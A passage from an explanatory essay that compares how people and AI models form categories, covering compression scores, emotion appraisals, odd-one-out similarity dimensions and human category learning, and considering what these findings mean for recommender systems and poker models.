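Here *n*꜀ is the number of items in group *c*. The part in brackets is how many bits an item's group gives about which item it is. If eight animals form two groups of four, it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, because knowing the group halves the possibilities. If each animal has its own group, it is 3 bits. The spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β sets how much the spread counts.

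Putting all eight items in one group needs no bits but leaves a large spread, and giving each item its own group removes the spread but needs the most bits, so a good score requires a few compact groups. The models' groups scored better than the human categories at every number of groups the researchers tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep details useful for flexible reasoning.

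That conclusion goes beyond the result. The models' groups came from *k*-means, which is designed to make this spread small. People formed categories such as "furniture" for other reasons, so human categories were always likely to score worse. The test shows that human categories are not the most compact way to divide a set of embeddings. It is much weaker evidence about why people have the categories they do. The typicality result doesn't depend on the clustering, so it doesn't have this problem.

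### Emotions that are too distinct

*Too Categorical to be Human* compares emotions instead of objects, using appraisals, which are judgements about a situation, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took. The researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. They asked people and language models to imagine being in each situation and feeling a named emotion, then to rate the situation on 17 appraisal dimensions from 1 to 11. Seventy-two Americans rated 30 scenarios each, and eight language models rated all 270.

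Each scenario is then a point in a 17-dimensional space, and each emotion is a cloud of points. To compare two clouds, the researchers measured, roughly, how far the points of one would have to move to turn it into the other (the Wasserstein distance). They compared the clouds for different emotions, and random halves of the cloud for a single emotion. In all eight models, different emotions were further apart than in people, and scenarios for the same emotion were more alike. The pattern was strongest in two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

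| Measure | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the emotion from the ratings, out of 15 (F1 score, maximum 1) | 0.26 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Telling two emotions apart (accuracy, chance 0.50) | 0.76 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Dimensions that effectively separate two emotions | 9.1 | 2.8–4.0 |

For guilt, a model gives similar ratings to a forgotten birthday and a broken promise, while people's ratings vary more. The models also resembled each other more than groups of people did.

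When the researchers didn't name the emotion for the models, the differences shrank but remained, even among scenarios where a model inferred the intended emotion, so naming it was not the main cause. Telling models to answer as people of various nationalities changed almost nothing. Giving them personalities increased the variation, but the personalities that increased it most also moved the models' ratings further from the human pattern.

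Part of the contrast may come from comparing one model with many people. Each person rated only about two scenarios per emotion, so the human cloud for guilt combines the habits of many raters. The researchers report that the results hold after checks for sampling noise. But they also found that people's individual differences were consistent across sets of scenarios, so some of the spread in the human cloud lies between people, and a single person's concept of guilt could be narrower than the cloud suggests. Having a few people each rate all 270 scenarios would make the comparison fairer.

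The same uniformity appears in simpler tasks. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), people and models were asked for the first word that came to mind for each of 490 prompts. A hundred people gave an average of 38.4 different answers per prompt, compared with 14.5 for Mistral, 6.8 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen. Making the models' output more random increased the variety but generally made the answers less like people's.

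Learning to predict text may not be enough to make different emotions distinct in a model. The emotion researchers examined versions of one model, Olmo 3, saved at different stages of training. After the first stage, in which the model learned from general text, scenarios for the same emotion were already too alike, but different emotions were less distinct than they are for people. The emotions became more distinct mainly in the next stage, when the model trained on reasoning-heavy material.

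### An "animal" dimension that includes cages

Odd-one-out choices show in more detail where categories differ. Researchers can use millions of these choices between objects in the THINGS image set to estimate a few dozen dimensions that explain which objects a person or model treats as similar. They then name each dimension based on the objects that score highest on it.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* compares 68 dimensions from people with 70 from VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. Both sets include an animal dimension, but some pictures of animals scored high on the human dimension and very low on the network's, while pictures of cages and wire mesh scored high on the network's. Similarly, the network's version of a string dimension also responded to other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

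The researchers saw how different the boundaries were only when they compared the dimensions' scores with human scores, including on pictures where the two disagreed. In the usual checks, they had highlighted the parts of each picture that drove a dimension, generated new pictures to maximise it, and changed colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results had mostly agreed with the labels people gave. Most studies of recommenders stop after checking that a latent's top films fit its label.

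Du and colleagues did the same with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, two models from 2023. They found 66 dimensions for each model and compared them with 66 from people. By a fairly lenient standard (a correlation above 0.2), 38 dimensions were common to people and both models, including ones for animals, food and vehicles. People also had dimensions for red, white and black, which the models lacked. This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, which was given only written descriptions of the objects, and these often don't mention colour, but Gemini was given the pictures and still had no dimensions for specific colours.

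The models also divided some categories more finely than people did. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for fruit and for vegetables, and for wild animals and for livestock, whereas people's choices mainly reflected "food" and "animal". People can tell a carrot from an apple, but they gave the difference less weight when choosing the odd one out. A model can therefore represent every distinction that people make and still weight them differently.

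### Near neighbours and distant ones

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of odd-one-out question. Some concern the boundary of a class, as when two pictures show dogs and the third doesn't. Others require fine distinctions within one category, and the rest require comparisons between broadly different things. The table shows how often image networks agreed with the majority of people. Guessing would score 33%.

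| Question | Networks | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of a class | 70–94% | 89% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 66% |
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 62% |

The networks did best on class boundaries, but several had trained on pictures that people had already sorted into classes. They did worst on relations between broad categories. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Its categories could each match a human one and still be misplaced relative to each other, as with the model that puts bats next to birds.

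Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained the networks further on simulated human judgements. The networks' agreement with people on the broad comparisons rose to 66–69%. This is higher than the agreement between individual people, which is possible because the researchers scored the networks against the majority answer. The networks' uncertainty also became better at predicting which questions people answered slowly. The networks could therefore learn this human structure, but their original training had not been enough to produce it.

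### What predicts a good match

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks' representations could predict how people learn a new category. In one task, 91 people delivered pictured objects to one of two dinosaurs, where one might like metallic things, for instance, and the other non-metallic things. Nobody told the participants the rule, and each picture appeared only once, so they had to generalise from feedback on earlier pictures. In another task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures whose rewards depended on a similar property.

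For each of 86 pretrained networks, the researchers fitted a simple linear model to the network's representations of the pictures a participant had already seen. They used the linear model's prediction for the next picture to predict the participant's choice. Nearly all the networks did better than chance. Versions of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with their captions, took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task.

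| Property of the network | Correlation with how well it predicted people |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task itself | 0.73 |
| Similarity to the features that defined the task | 0.67 |
| Number of training images | 0.52 |
| Number of parameters | 0.48 |
| Separation between classes of object | 0.29 |

People mostly chose correctly, so any network that does the task well will predict many of their choices. But 16 networks, 14 of them versions of CLIP, predicted choices in the category task better than the features that defined the right answers. These networks must also have captured something about people's mistakes or hesitations.

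Among networks of the same size trained on the same images, those that also learned from captions predicted human behaviour better than those that learned from images alone, so CLIP's advantage did not come only from having more data. The image-only networks separated classes more sharply, which shows that more sharply separated categories are not always closer to human ones.

Demircan and colleagues also tested three earlier methods for making networks more human-like, and none consistently improved the predictions. Muttenthaler and colleagues had more success with a newer method, but they measured human likeness mainly with similarity judgements, the kind of data their method trains networks to imitate. A network can apparently learn to judge similarity as people do without becoming a better model of how people learn categories.

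### From text and pictures to clicks and bets

These systems learned from text and images, not from records of people's choices. No published study seems to have compared human typicality ratings or category boundaries with the representations of a recommender or a game model. The closest tests use labels. *ImplicitSLIM and How it Improves Embedding-based Collaborative Filtering* (2024) checks how often a film and its nearest neighbour in a recommender share at least one genre, so a slasher film next to a horror comedy counts as a success. Kozaczuk and colleagues searched for horror fans, whom they defined by titles such as *Halloween*, *Friday the 13th* and *Scream*, all obvious examples of horror. In chess, Lomasov and colleagues looked for human concepts with three methods, all of which test only whether a concept can be decoded.

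The warning about labels is the safest finding to apply to recommenders. If an "animal" dimension can pass several checks and still include cages, a horror latent could have equally odd boundaries. Assuming that recommenders share the language models' particular faults is riskier. A language model tends to give one typical answer whoever is asking, but a recommender has to predict different choices for different people, so it may preserve more of the variation between them.

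Word2Vec and GloVe are probably the closest comparison to a recommender, because they learn from which words occur together, much as a recommender learns from which films the same people watch. In tests by Shani and colleagues, they recovered broad categories well, and methods of this kind had correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 with human typicality judgments. A recommender might perform similarly, with errors of its own. Many viewers would call *Psycho* a classic example of horror, but a recommender could place it far from the centre of the genre if the people who watch it are mostly fans of old Hollywood films.

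The training data also limit which parts of a category a model can learn. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and language models on about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text did not recover the features of concepts that depend on the senses and movement. By the same reasoning, a recommender should learn how frightening a film is if that affects who watches it, but should learn that most of the film takes place at night only if viewers choose films for that reason.

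People's category boundaries are not always firm. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), people judged whether recommended products were exact matches, substitutes, complements or irrelevant. They agreed with the researchers' labels 71% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly between exact matches and substitutes. A model with the human categories should be uncertain about the same products, but a test that scores it only against the researchers' labels would penalise that uncertainty.

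Odd-one-out questions would work for poker too. Suppose players see three starting hands: two kings, two twos, and an ace with a king. A beginner might pick the ace and king as the odd one out, because the other hands are pairs. An experienced player might pick the twos, because she would bet strongly with either of the other hands. A model trained on experienced players' bets should also pick the twos if it has learned to group hands as they do. A probe for "pair" would not test for this, because it would score both groupings by the beginner's rule.
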